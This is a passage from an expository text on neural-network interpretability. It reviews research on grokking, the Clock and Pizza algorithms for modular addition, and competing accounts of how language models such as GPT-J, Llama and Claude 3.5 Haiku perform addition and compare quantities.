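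Another rival explanation, catastrophic forgetting, does predict some reversal, because neural networks often lose old abilities when they train on new data. Suppose some reversal has a probability of 0.9 under the efficiency account and 0.6 under forgetting. Observing one then favours efficiency by only 1.5 to 1. If a more specific result, a sharp threshold that does not depend on the strength of weight decay, has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, observing it favours efficiency by 8 to 1.

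This evidence may not favour the efficiency explanation over every newer theory. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) gives a mathematical account of two-layer networks in which the number of training examples determines whether learned features remain stable. A theory of this kind might also predict that a network would lose the rule when trained on too little data.

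Varma and colleagues thought that a network trained on a dataset near the critical size might end up with a mixture of both circuits and middling accuracy. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did, including one that reached 83% accuracy. This is weaker support, because their theory also allowed for one circuit to dominate.

### Grokking without weight decay

The main gap in this account is that grokking can occur without weight decay, as it did in Power and colleagues' division experiment. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent, the standard training method, may also tend to produce efficient circuits.

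Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, but rounding errors may explain failures like this. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) describes runs without weight decay in which grokking started and then abruptly stopped because rounding errors had reduced the training signal from many examples to zero. A failure to grok without weight decay is therefore weak evidence that only weight decay favours the rule.

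*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reviews an alternative explanation by Kumar and colleagues, in which the network first relies on its initial features and later learns better ones. They produced grokking this way with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. Grokking therefore does not require weight decay, but weight decay may still have caused it in the networks that Varma and colleagues studied.

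### Tests of the two-circuit picture

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested the idea that grokking depends on whether a network memorises or generalises faster. They measured how long small transformers of many sizes took to memorise random labels and to generalise on modular division. Some networks generalised without any delay, even though they had more than enough capacity to memorise, because they generalised faster than they memorised. Enough capacity therefore does not guarantee that a network memorises first.

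Larger networks memorised faster. Song and Ye's fitted formula gives about 1,000 epochs to memorise a dataset that takes up 40% of a network's capacity, but only about 37 for one that takes up 10%. The size at which memorising became faster than generalising correlated with the size at which consistent grokking began, although the two did not match exactly. Their formulas predicted that no network size would grok consistently beyond a modulus of about 168. At moduli of 197 and 199, no size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. One weakness is that a network may memorise while it is learning to generalise, so the times for the two processes are not cleanly separate.

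In *ExPLAIND*, Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025) intervened more directly by copying the attention layer and the first linear layer from a network that had grokked into a new network with otherwise random weights. The new network generalised within 200 steps and skipped the usual memorisation phase, as we would expect if the delay comes from the time needed to learn the generalising circuit. They also found that the input and output layers adjusted to these middle layers late in training, so the final phase seems to involve more than removing stored answers.

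Results from He and colleagues raise the question of whether there are two separate circuits. Each unit in their network began with a random mixture of frequencies, all of which grew during memorisation. The frequency that started strongest and best aligned between the unit's input and output weights grew fastest. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies, and test loss fell sharply. On this account, the memorising solution is a noisy version of the trigonometric one.

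The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. The weaker frequencies could be the memorising circuit and the dominant ones the generalising circuit, even though they share units, as Liu and Lu found in networks trained on wrong labels. But Varma and colleagues say their explanation relies on there being no circuits between the two kinds, whereas gradual cleaning would pass through many intermediate stages. Some of their own runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. They suspect that these runs moved through a series of increasingly efficient generalising circuits, which suggests that intermediate circuits sometimes exist.

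*MINAR* (2026) found that networks trained to carry out algorithms formed a single generalising circuit early, which regularisation later shrank. The connections it lost had been a necessary part of the circuit, not leftovers from memorisation. However, these networks generalised almost as soon as they fitted the training data, so this is little evidence against two circuits in networks that grok.

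Other work makes it harder to infer a mechanism from a late rise in accuracy. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that transformers that combine facts followed the same reasoning paths whether or not they had grokked. It concludes that grokking brought memorised facts into an existing circuit. It also reports "fake grokking", in which test accuracy rises late without the expected circuit forming. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that the same periodic computation for modular addition can occupy anything from a small part of the network to nearly all of it, depending on the learning rule.

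Some accounts of grokking are compatible because they describe it at different levels. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) compares grokking to the slow relaxation of glass. On this account, training gets stuck for a long time among solutions that generalise poorly, although solutions that generalise well are far more numerous. The paper treats competition between circuits as a possible finer-grained description of grokking, so evidence for its account need not count against that of Varma and colleagues.

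## Two algorithms for modular addition that may be one

According to Nanda and colleagues, a network does modular addition by treating numbers as angles and applying the angle-addition formulas. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this procedure the Clock and argued that some networks use a different one, the Pizza. Both procedures place the numbers on a circle and give correct answers, so neither correct answers nor a circle in the weights is evidence for one over the other.

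The researchers trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, using 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs. In an ordinary transformer, how much information an attention head takes from each number depends on the numbers themselves. In another version, the researchers held these amounts constant, so attention could only add up information from the two numbers. They concluded that a typical network with ordinary attention used the Clock and a typical network with constant attention used the Pizza.

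### How each algorithm adds

At frequency k, both algorithms represent the number a by the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/59.

The Clock then adds the two angles. This requires multiplication, because the angle-addition formulas contain products such as cos(wa)cos(wb). Attention can supply these products, since it multiplies information from the input by weights that also depend on the input. Finally, the Clock gives each possible answer c the score

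cos(w(a + b − c)).

The Pizza instead finds the midpoint between the two points. On a 12-hour clock with frequency 1, the pairs 4 and 4, 3 and 5, and 2 and 6 all add up to 8, and their midpoints lie on the line from the centre to 4 o'clock. 12 and 8 also add up to 8 o'clock, but their midpoint lies on the other side of the centre, towards 10 o'clock. So every pair that adds up to 8 has its midpoint on the line through 4 and 10, and every other sum has its own line. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the sum. 4 o'clock is at 120°, which doubles to 240°, or 8 o'clock, and 10 o'clock is at 300°, which doubles to 600°, also 8 o'clock.

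A network can double an angle without multiplying its inputs together. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t (both equal 1 at 0°, 0 at 45° and −1 at 90°). Units that apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can easily compute absolute values because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, and this factor carries through to the Pizza's score for c:

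|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

Here are the scores on the 12-hour clock for the right answer, 8, and for a wrong answer, 9:

| Pair | Clock, answer 8 | Clock, answer 9 | Pizza, answer 8 | Pizza, answer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

The Clock's scores are the same for all three pairs. The Pizza's scores get weaker as the two numbers get further apart on the circle, and for 1 + 7 every answer scores 0. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, but so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, which add up to 10, so the midpoint doesn't determine the sum. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite each other, but some are nearly opposite.

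### Evidence for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to compare the networks.

*Gradient symmetry* is the average similarity between the effects on an output score of small changes to the two vectors that represent the input numbers. If a network starts by averaging the two vectors, the same small change to either one has the same effect. If it multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the other, just as adding 0.1 to x always adds 0.1 to x + y but adds 0.1y to xy. A pure Pizza would score 100%. For a pure Clock with one circle, the similarity for a pair (a, b) is cos(w(a − b)), which averages zero over all pairs.

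*Distance irrelevance* measures how little the scores of the correct answers depend on a − b. The researchers group the pairs by a − b, find the standard deviation of these scores within each group, and divide the average of those standard deviations by the standard deviation over all pairs. A Pizza with one circle would get 0, because its correct-answer scores depend only on a − b. For a perfect Clock the measure would be undefined, because every correct answer gets the same score. In a real network that resembles the Clock, a high value means only that the remaining variation has little to do with a − b.

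| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

They also kept one circle in the constant-attention network's inputs, removed the rest, and compared all the outputs with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. The two formulas are so alike that the Clock formula would explain about 80% even if the outputs followed the Pizza formula exactly, so the 75% is not a sign that the network is partly a Clock.

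With a single circle, the constant-attention network got only 32.8% of all pairs right and failed completely at certain values of a − b, as the Pizza predicts. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. It was running several copies of the Pizza in parallel at different frequencies. Two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others, so where one copy fails, another usually works.

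### Does either measure entail an algorithm?

When the measures conflict, Zhong and colleagues use gradient symmetry to rule out the Clock and distance irrelevance to identify the Pizza. Near-perfect symmetry is incompatible with the Clock because the Clock has to multiply information from the two inputs, which makes the gradients differ. But symmetry is weak evidence for the Pizza in particular, because any procedure that starts by adding the two vectors would have it, including a lookup table keyed by their sum.

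The dependence on a − b is more distinctive. Even so, the researchers prove that any combination of the sines and cosines of two angles that treats both angles alike contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2). So the factor appears as soon as a network adds the two points, whatever the later layers do. A low distance irrelevance is good evidence that a network adds the points, but little evidence of how it gets from there to the answer. The researchers accept this, and define the Pizza by its output pattern rather than by the exact circuit that produces it. The pattern does entail the Pizza under that definition, but only because "Pizza" now covers a family of procedures.

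Ruling out the Clock does not establish the Pizza either, since there are other possibilities. Only 34% of their one-layer networks had circular representations, and in some of the others the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve. A network might also use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

Whether a network learned the Clock or the Pizza seemed to depend on its design. As the researchers kept more of the ordinary attention, the learned algorithm changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and in wider networks the change came at a higher level of attention. But after several tries with a very wide network and full attention, they trained one that met their criteria for a Pizza, with a gradient symmetry of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156.

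### How the middle layer doubles an angle

*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the middle layer, the block of ordinary units between attention and the output, works in networks with constant attention. Leaving aside the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, a typical unit computes ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)], with a phase φ that varies from unit to unit. It then adds to the score of each answer c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ), where the phase is twice that on the input side.

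A single unit is a poor guide to the sum. However, the phases are spread roughly evenly round the circle, so adding up the units approximates an integral over a full turn:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)).

Each unit contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. In the network they studied most closely, the error was 3–5% of the integral's typical size. They also trained 150 other networks. In 100 of the 151, every unit had the same main frequency on its input and output sides, and the errors in those 100 were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. He and colleagues later found the same doubled and evenly spread phases in two-layer networks, and describe the result as a majority vote in which the units' errors cancel out.

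Yip and colleagues also calculated a limit on the error directly from the weights, without running the network on every pair. The limit is loose, at 48–70% of the integral's typical size, but it holds for every input. This is a rare case where evidence about a network, in this case its weights, entails something about how well an explanation fits.

Their other result is a problem for identifying the algorithm from the outputs. The Clock formula fitted the whole output of these supposed Pizza networks better than the Pizza formula did, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. Yet the networks' middle layer receives only the sum of the two numbers' vectors, so they cannot multiply the inputs as the Clock requires. When the researchers looked only at the part of the output that comes from absolute values, the Pizza formula fitted better, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.85.

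This happens because most units also respond weakly at twice their main frequency. This response adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)), which helps most where the Pizza is weakest. On the 12-hour clock, adding 0.4 times this term changes the scores of the right answer for 4 + 4, 2 + 6 and 1 + 7 from 1, 0.5 and 0 to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4. The new scores are much more even, as they would be for a Clock.

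Zhong and colleagues had seen circles with the same formula, which they called "accompanying pizzas", but thought they mattered little because removing them reduced accuracy only to 99.7%. Accuracy would not reveal their effect on the scores, since the right answer can still score highest when its lead changes. Keeping a single circle also removes the doubled frequency from the inputs, which probably explains why the Pizza formula did so well in their test. A network whose outputs follow the Clock formula therefore need not run the Clock algorithm.

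### A more abstract algorithm behind both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

The exact theorem breaks a problem into smaller ones. Suppose we want to add two numbers modulo 91, which is 7 × 13. We can find the sum's remainder on division by 7, say 3, and by 13, say 10. The first remainder narrows the answer to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second narrows it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10, so that is the answer.

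This does not work for 59, which is prime, but a network can do something similar with frequencies. At frequency 17, numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours on the circle, because 17 × 7 is one more than a multiple of 59. If the right answer is 20, then 6, 13, 27 and 34 also score highly. At frequency 3, numbers that differ by 20 are neighbours, so the numbers that score highly are 39, 0, 20, 40 and 1. Again, only 20 is on both lists. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of neighbours an approximate coset. They prove that, if each frequency contributes a simple wave to the output, a set of random frequencies whose size is proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is usually enough to separate the right answer from the rest.

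Their experiments covered transformers with both kinds of attention and networks without attention, with one to four layers. In all of them, most units in the first layer received the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as predicted. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that divide it. There is no obvious reason for this unless exact remainders are useful for the computation.

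The logarithmic count does not hold for one-layer networks without trained input vectors, which learn every available frequency. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why the other networks learn so few.

This account does not conflict with that of Zhong and colleagues. McCracken and colleagues say that very different Pizza or Clock circuits could compute the features their algorithm needs. Both circuits would combine several frequencies to narrow down the answer, so evidence for the abstract algorithm does not favour either circuit.

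### The disc and the torus

The conflict arose when Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the networks in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. They grouped the units in the first middle layer by frequency and recorded each unit's input, before ReLU, for each of the 3,481 pairs. For each group, every pair becomes a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and the points together form a shape.

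The shape depends on the phases. Suppose a unit receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ). If φ = ψ, this equals

(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) cos φ − (sin(wa) + sin(wb)) sin φ.

Only the two quantities in brackets depend on the inputs, and they are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, so the points fill a disc. If φ and ψ vary separately, the units together carry four quantities: cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). These give the position of a on one circle and of b on another, and all such combinations form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The Clock would produce a ring. Pairs with the same sum, such as 4 + 4 and 1 + 7 on the 12-hour clock, would share a point on the ring, whereas on the disc 4 + 4 is at the edge and 1 + 7 is at the centre.

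They prove that one of these two shapes, the disc or the torus, occurs with probability 1 under certain assumptions. Every unit must receive exactly one wave in a and one in b, of equal size and frequency. The phases must vary continuously. They must also follow the same distribution for a and b, which is plausible because a + b = b + a.

The theorem excludes the Clock, but so does its first assumption alone. The Clock's cos(w(a + b)) expands into products of waves in a and waves in b, and no sum of a wave in a and a wave in b can equal it. The case against the Clock therefore depends on whether real units meet this assumption.

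The researchers downloaded two of the original trained networks, one that Zhong and colleagues had classified as a Clock and one as a Pizza. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. In both networks, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance at the frequency examined. In a network that receives the two numbers' vectors side by side instead of added together, four directions explained about 25% each, as expected for a torus.

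The points filled a disc, which counts against the Clock. The units in the supposed Clock were also most active when a and b were close together, which was meant to be a sign of a Pizza. The 99% alone does not count against the Clock, because a ring also fits in two dimensions.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 one-layer networks for each of four designs and found the input pair (a, b) that activated each unit most. If a unit's two phases are equal, this pair has a = b. The pairs clustered near a = b in very similar ways in networks with ordinary attention and networks with constant attention. On a measure that is zero for identical distributions, these two designs differed by about 0.03, while ordinary attention differed from the side-by-side design by 0.17. The 0.03 difference was still statistically significant.

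For deeper networks, the researchers told the shapes apart with software that counts holes. A disc has none, a ring has one loop and a torus has two. With either kind of attention, the first layer usually formed a disc and later layers formed a disc or a ring. The software tends to miss small holes, and the researchers checked by hand and found that some apparent discs in the outputs were rings.

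### Was the Clock account false?

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". A conference abstract by largely the same researchers, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, instead describes the Clock and the Pizza as instances of the same mechanism, "not competing interpretations". It says that networks with either kind of attention contain Pizza-like units in the first layer and Clock-like interactions in later layers and outputs. Later work has not settled on one view. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites the Clock and the Pizza as proof that a task can have several algorithmic solutions, but also credits a 2025 paper with unifying all the known ones.

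Whether the Clock account excludes the Pizza depends on which part of the account we mean. Nobody disputes the circles, and the output formula is roughly right even for networks that cannot multiply their inputs. But the Clock account also says that attention adds the angles before the middle layer, which does exclude the Pizza. If attention adds the angles, then for a given circle in a given network, 4 + 4 and 1 + 7 arrive at the middle layer as the same point. The disc in the downloaded network is strong evidence that they do not, so this part of the account seems to be false of that network, even if the two accounts agree at a coarser level.

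It is also easy to find agreement between designs when we describe them coarsely. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that all four designs compute the same map from a torus to a circle, in different steps. Two numbers on circles define a point on a torus, and their sum is a point on a circle, so any network that starts from such circles and adds correctly must compute this map. Saying that a network computes it comes close to saying that the network can add. The claim that three of the designs form a disc on the way is more informative. The side-by-side design forms a torus, and whether that makes it a different algorithm depends on how much detail we include when describing an algorithm.

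The torus also weakens the earlier case for the Clock, in a small example of the problem of unconceived alternatives. Side-by-side networks have low gradient symmetry and high distance irrelevance, as a Clock should, but they do not add the angles before the middle layer. The two measures therefore favour the Clock over the Pizza but not over the torus, which, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, nobody had previously identified.

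The original measurements still show a real difference between ordinary and constant attention. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed gradient symmetry for every combination of inputs and output, the results for the two kinds of attention overlapped, but their distributions differed by 0.78. The two most different designs without attention differed by 1.35. For distance irrelevance, the corresponding figures were 0.21 and 1.25. They therefore overstate the similarity when they say that ordinary and constant attention are very close on every measure.

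The difference may come from a small amount of multiplication. They report that a few first-layer units in networks with ordinary attention receive a Clock-like term as well as the simple waves, and they describe attention as a weak non-linearity. This would fit the original Clock network's gradient symmetry of 33%, which is well above the zero of a pure Clock but far below the 100% of a pure Pizza. A weak product term could change the gradients a lot while barely changing the disc, because gradients depend on how a network would respond to vectors slightly different from the 59 it has learned, while the disc describes its response to those 59.

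## How language models add numbers: one algorithm or many rules of thumb

The networks in the last two sections did only modular addition. Language models learn ordinary addition as a by-product of predicting text, and researchers have proposed at least four accounts of how they do it. A model might apply many narrow rules, add angles, work out the sum's rough size and last digit separately, or handle each digit in its own circuit. All four methods give the right answer to an easy sum such as 36 + 59, so a correct answer does not favour any one account over the others.

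Most of the models below read a number such as 36 as a single token, so they have to produce the whole answer at once rather than digit by digit.

### Narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four public models, chiefly Llama 3 8B. They replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from another calculation. They found that a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the final position, where blocks of ordinary units in the later layers produce the answer. When they replaced everything outside this circuit with average activations, the circuit retained 96% of the model's performance, measured by how close the correct answer came to having the highest score.

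The 96% figure shows where the model does arithmetic, but not how. To find out how, Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activation of individual units for every pair of numbers. About 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for correct answers. Many responded to a simple pattern, such as an even first number or a result between 150 and 180. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to at least one pattern. A match required an overlap of more than 60% between the calculations that activated the unit and those that fitted the pattern.

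For 36 + 59, one group of units might favour results from 90 to 99, another might favour multiples of 5, and a third might favour odd numbers. Only 95 satisfies all three. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", and consider it neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation of whole sums.

To test this, they silenced all the units that followed a particular rule. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell more on calculations that fitted the rule than on others. In Pythia-6.9B, accuracy fell close to zero when they silenced 25 units per layer, chosen from those that followed the rules relevant to each calculation.

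The rules do not explain the model's mistakes very well. On average, the calculations it got wrong had more applicable units than those it got right. The units' combined push towards the correct answer was only slightly weaker when the model was wrong.

### Angles on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, mainly in GPT-J, which gets 80.5% of them right. They found that the activations for a number a roughly follow a straight line combined with four circles:

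a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A line combined with one circle traces a helix, and the researchers use the same word for all four circles together. They propose that GPT-J adds with the Clock procedure that Nanda and colleagues found in small networks. It would combine the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum and then read off the answer. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

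| Period | 36 | 59 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, or 100 more or less |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Divisible by 5 |
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |

The researchers tested the helix by running GPT-J with a different first number and inserting activations for the original number. The real activations raised the score of the original answer by 8.34, and activations calculated from the helix raised it by 7.21 (86% as much). Activations calculated from a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit just any data.

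They also modelled the inputs of 4,587 units, about 1% of the total, as waves in the first number, the second number and the sum. With all other units held at their average values, the modelled inputs gave about 75% of the performance of the real inputs.

However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the addition itself, the step that combines the helices for the two numbers into the helix for their sum. They suspect that the model uses the angle-addition formulas. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J, and they think Llama probably adds somewhat differently.

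### Rough size and last digit

Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, using a method described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). They trained "features" to stand in for the model's ordinary units, then traced which features contributed to the answer. Each feature is active on few inputs and often has a recognisable meaning.

One path led from "about 36" and "about 60" to "the sum is near 92". Another led from the last digits, 6 and 9, to "the sum ends in 5". A third had intermediate precision. Together, the three paths gave 95.

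The last-digit path passed through a feature for the pair "6 and 9", like an entry in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such a step. Suppose a unit is meant to respond only when two numbers add up to 5. It receives a contribution from each number and responds if the total passes a threshold. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same sum as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because each pair of totals contains the same four contributions. A unit that responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also respond to at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

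The researchers tested the paths by reversing the activity of features in the real model. Suppressing "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 we would expect from 6 + 6. Suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Haiku also uses the "6 and 9" feature when completing a journal citation. Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959. When they replaced this feature with one for "9 and 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that Haiku computes the whole sum rather than simply recalling "36 + 59 = 95", although it does seem to have memorised the one-digit addition table.

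When asked how it got 95, Haiku described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This description doesn't favour any of the accounts, because the model learned to explain addition from human explanations and would probably give the same description whichever method it used.

It is hard to say how much of Haiku's addition the paths explain. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases it captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The method also does not explain the attention patterns, which it takes as given.

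### A circuit for each digit

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue that models handle the hundreds, tens and ones in separate circuits. "Modular" here means made of separate parts. They used three-digit calculations with no carrying. For each digit position, they selected the network units whose activity best distinguished the digit pairs at that position, such as 7 + 1 from 4 + 5. They then replaced those units' activations with activations from another sum.

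For example, copying the units-digit circuit from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 changed the answer from 578 to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps changed only the intended digit in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

In 36 + 59, these circuits would get 5 from 6 + 9 and 8 from 3 + 5. Something else would have to carry the 1 to make 95, and the researchers have not identified it.

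### Do the accounts describe the same thing?

| Account | Models | Numbers added | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow rules | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Any that fit in one token, up to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B | Single units |
| Helix | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | 0–99 | Whole activation vectors, attention heads and single units |
| Rough size and last digit | Claude 3.5 Haiku and an 18-layer model | 0–99 | Features of a substitute model |
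| Digit circuits | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Olmo 2 7B, Gemma 2 9B | 100–999, mostly without carrying | Large groups of units |

The digit-circuit research did not include Haiku, so Haiku may have a rough-size path even if Llama has digit circuits. The helix and the digit circuits may also both be right, because they concern different numbers, and GPT-J seems to represent numbers of 100 or more differently from smaller ones. The narrow rules and the helix are the most likely to conflict, because researchers studied both in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B on overlapping sums.

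Even these two accounts may be compatible, because a wave can look like a narrow rule when we examine one unit at a time. Suppose a unit receives a wave of period 10 that peaks when the sum ends in 5. The wave is 1 for those sums, 0.81 for sums ending in 4 or 6, and lower for the rest. If the unit responds only above 0.9, a researcher who plots its activity will label it "the result ends in 5". If the wave instead has period 100 and peaks at 95, and the threshold is 0.95, the researcher will label the unit "the result is between 90 and 100".

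Entries in an addition table can arise in the same way. Suppose a unit adds a wave that peaks when the first number ends in 6 to one that peaks when the second ends in 9. The waves sum to 2 for 36 + 59, and to at most 1.81 if either last digit changes. With a threshold of 1.9, the unit responds only when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9.

A list of narrow rules could therefore accurately describe the units in a model that represents numbers as waves. The 75% result suggests that this is at least partly true of GPT-J. Nikankin and colleagues, who wrote before the helix study, accept that models use periodic features but regard them as only part of the mechanism.

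Baeumel and colleagues suggest instead that the rules may be fragments of digit circuits. They looked at the 20 highest-scoring units per layer in each circuit of Llama 3 8B. For example, a unit for even results belonged to the units-digit circuit, and one for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds-digit circuit. They describe this analysis as preliminary.

The narrow-rule and helix accounts disagree mainly about how organised the computation is. Nikankin and colleagues describe the rules as unrelated, whereas the Clock requires a coordinated set of waves and a particular way of combining them. At some layers, a nine-term helix for the sum reproduced GPT-J's activity at the final position better than 27 general-purpose directions did. This would be surprising if the rules were unrelated, but less so if they were organised by decimal digits, since waves of period 2, 5 and 10 depend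 only on the last digit.

The helix for the sum does not prove that the model uses the Clock, though Kantamneni and Tegmark take it as compelling evidence. A lookup table with a hundred entries, one for each pair of last digits, could produce the sum's period-10 circle from the two inputs' circles without any trigonometric formula. Yip and colleagues found that small networks can produce outputs that fit the Clock formula without running the Clock.

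### Evidence that could separate them

GPT-J's mistakes may look like good evidence for the helix. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are exactly 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. The helix predicts errors of 10 if its four circles count equally, because the right answer then scores 4, an answer off by 10 scores 3.81, and an answer off by 1 scores only 1.12.

But the other accounts can predict these errors too. A model could get the last digit right but misjudge the rough size, or get only the tens digit wrong. The errors do favour all of these accounts over one in which the model adds along a number line, because that method would usually miss by a small amount.

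Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether GPT-J sometimes failed to carry. If it did, answers that are 10 too low should be especially common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, as when 36 + 59 becomes 85. They found no significant difference between sums that require a carry and sums that don't. This is evidence against the idea that GPT-J adds each digit separately and sometimes drops the carry, but not against digit circuits in the models Baeumel and colleagues studied.

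A better way to test the helix explanation against the narrow-range one would be to check whether a unit's response repeats. A unit that responds to results from 150 to 180 because of a wave of period 100 should also respond to results from 250 to 280, unless some other input cancels the wave, while a unit that only detects the range from 150 to 180 should not.

Researchers could also test whether a model combines last digits with a table or with broad waves. They could silence the units that respond most to "6 and 9" and then ask for 37 + 58, whose sum also ends in 5. This would leave the answer intact if the model uses separate table entries, but damage it if the model uses broad waves that depend on the sum. Nikankin and colleagues ran similar knock-out experiments, but they compared calculations that fit a rule with calculations that do not, without testing near misses separately. Haiku's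 narrow features are weak evidence for a table, because the training method rewards features that are rarely active and could split a broad wave into narrow pieces.

An experiment that Baeumel and colleagues designed to study carrying also helps to distinguish digit circuits from a rough-size path. They took 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the activations of the units-digit circuit with those from 347 + 415 = 762, so the last digit should become 2. If a separate circuit keeps the tens digit at 7, the answer should be 572. If the model instead keeps a rough size near 578, 582 is a better answer because it is closer to 578 than 572 is.

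In 200 such swaps in Llama 3 8B, answers like 572 gained the most probability and answers like 582 gained much less. For other digits, the answer with the original tens digit may be the closer one. But if the digits are evenly spread, each kind of answer is closer equally often, so a rough-size path alone would not explain why one kind gained so much more. The result favours digit circuits over a rough-size path alone in this model.

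However, it still allows for both mechanisms. In the main experiment, swapping the units-digit circuit reduced the probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points. Only 49 of those points went to answers made up of digits from the two correct results. The other 30 went to other answers, perhaps including some with about the right size and the new last digit.

### A direct contest over quantities

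Most of the addition studies test one explanation each. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) instead compared several explanations on the same models and questions. A typical question was "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?"

If r is the number and s is the size of the unit in metres, the correct answer depends on the margin:

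log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂.

In the example this is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04, so the second quantity is slightly larger. A model might convert both quantities to a common scale and compare them, or it might compare the numbers and the units separately and weigh the results. Here 110 is larger than 1.2, which favours the first quantity, but a metre is larger than a centimetre, which favours the second.

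The models made more mistakes when the margin was close to zero. That alone favours neither explanation, since a model that converts slightly inaccurately would also make more mistakes on close comparisons.

The researchers first tested how well each explanation predicts the model's answers. They measured how strongly a model preferred one quantity to the other, then fitted a linear formula to 20,000 questions and tested it on 5,000 more. The table gives the share of variance explained for metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, one of the seven models they studied. Close comparisons have a margin between −0.2 and 0.2.

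| What the formula uses | All questions | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| The exact margin | 0.69 | 0.02 |

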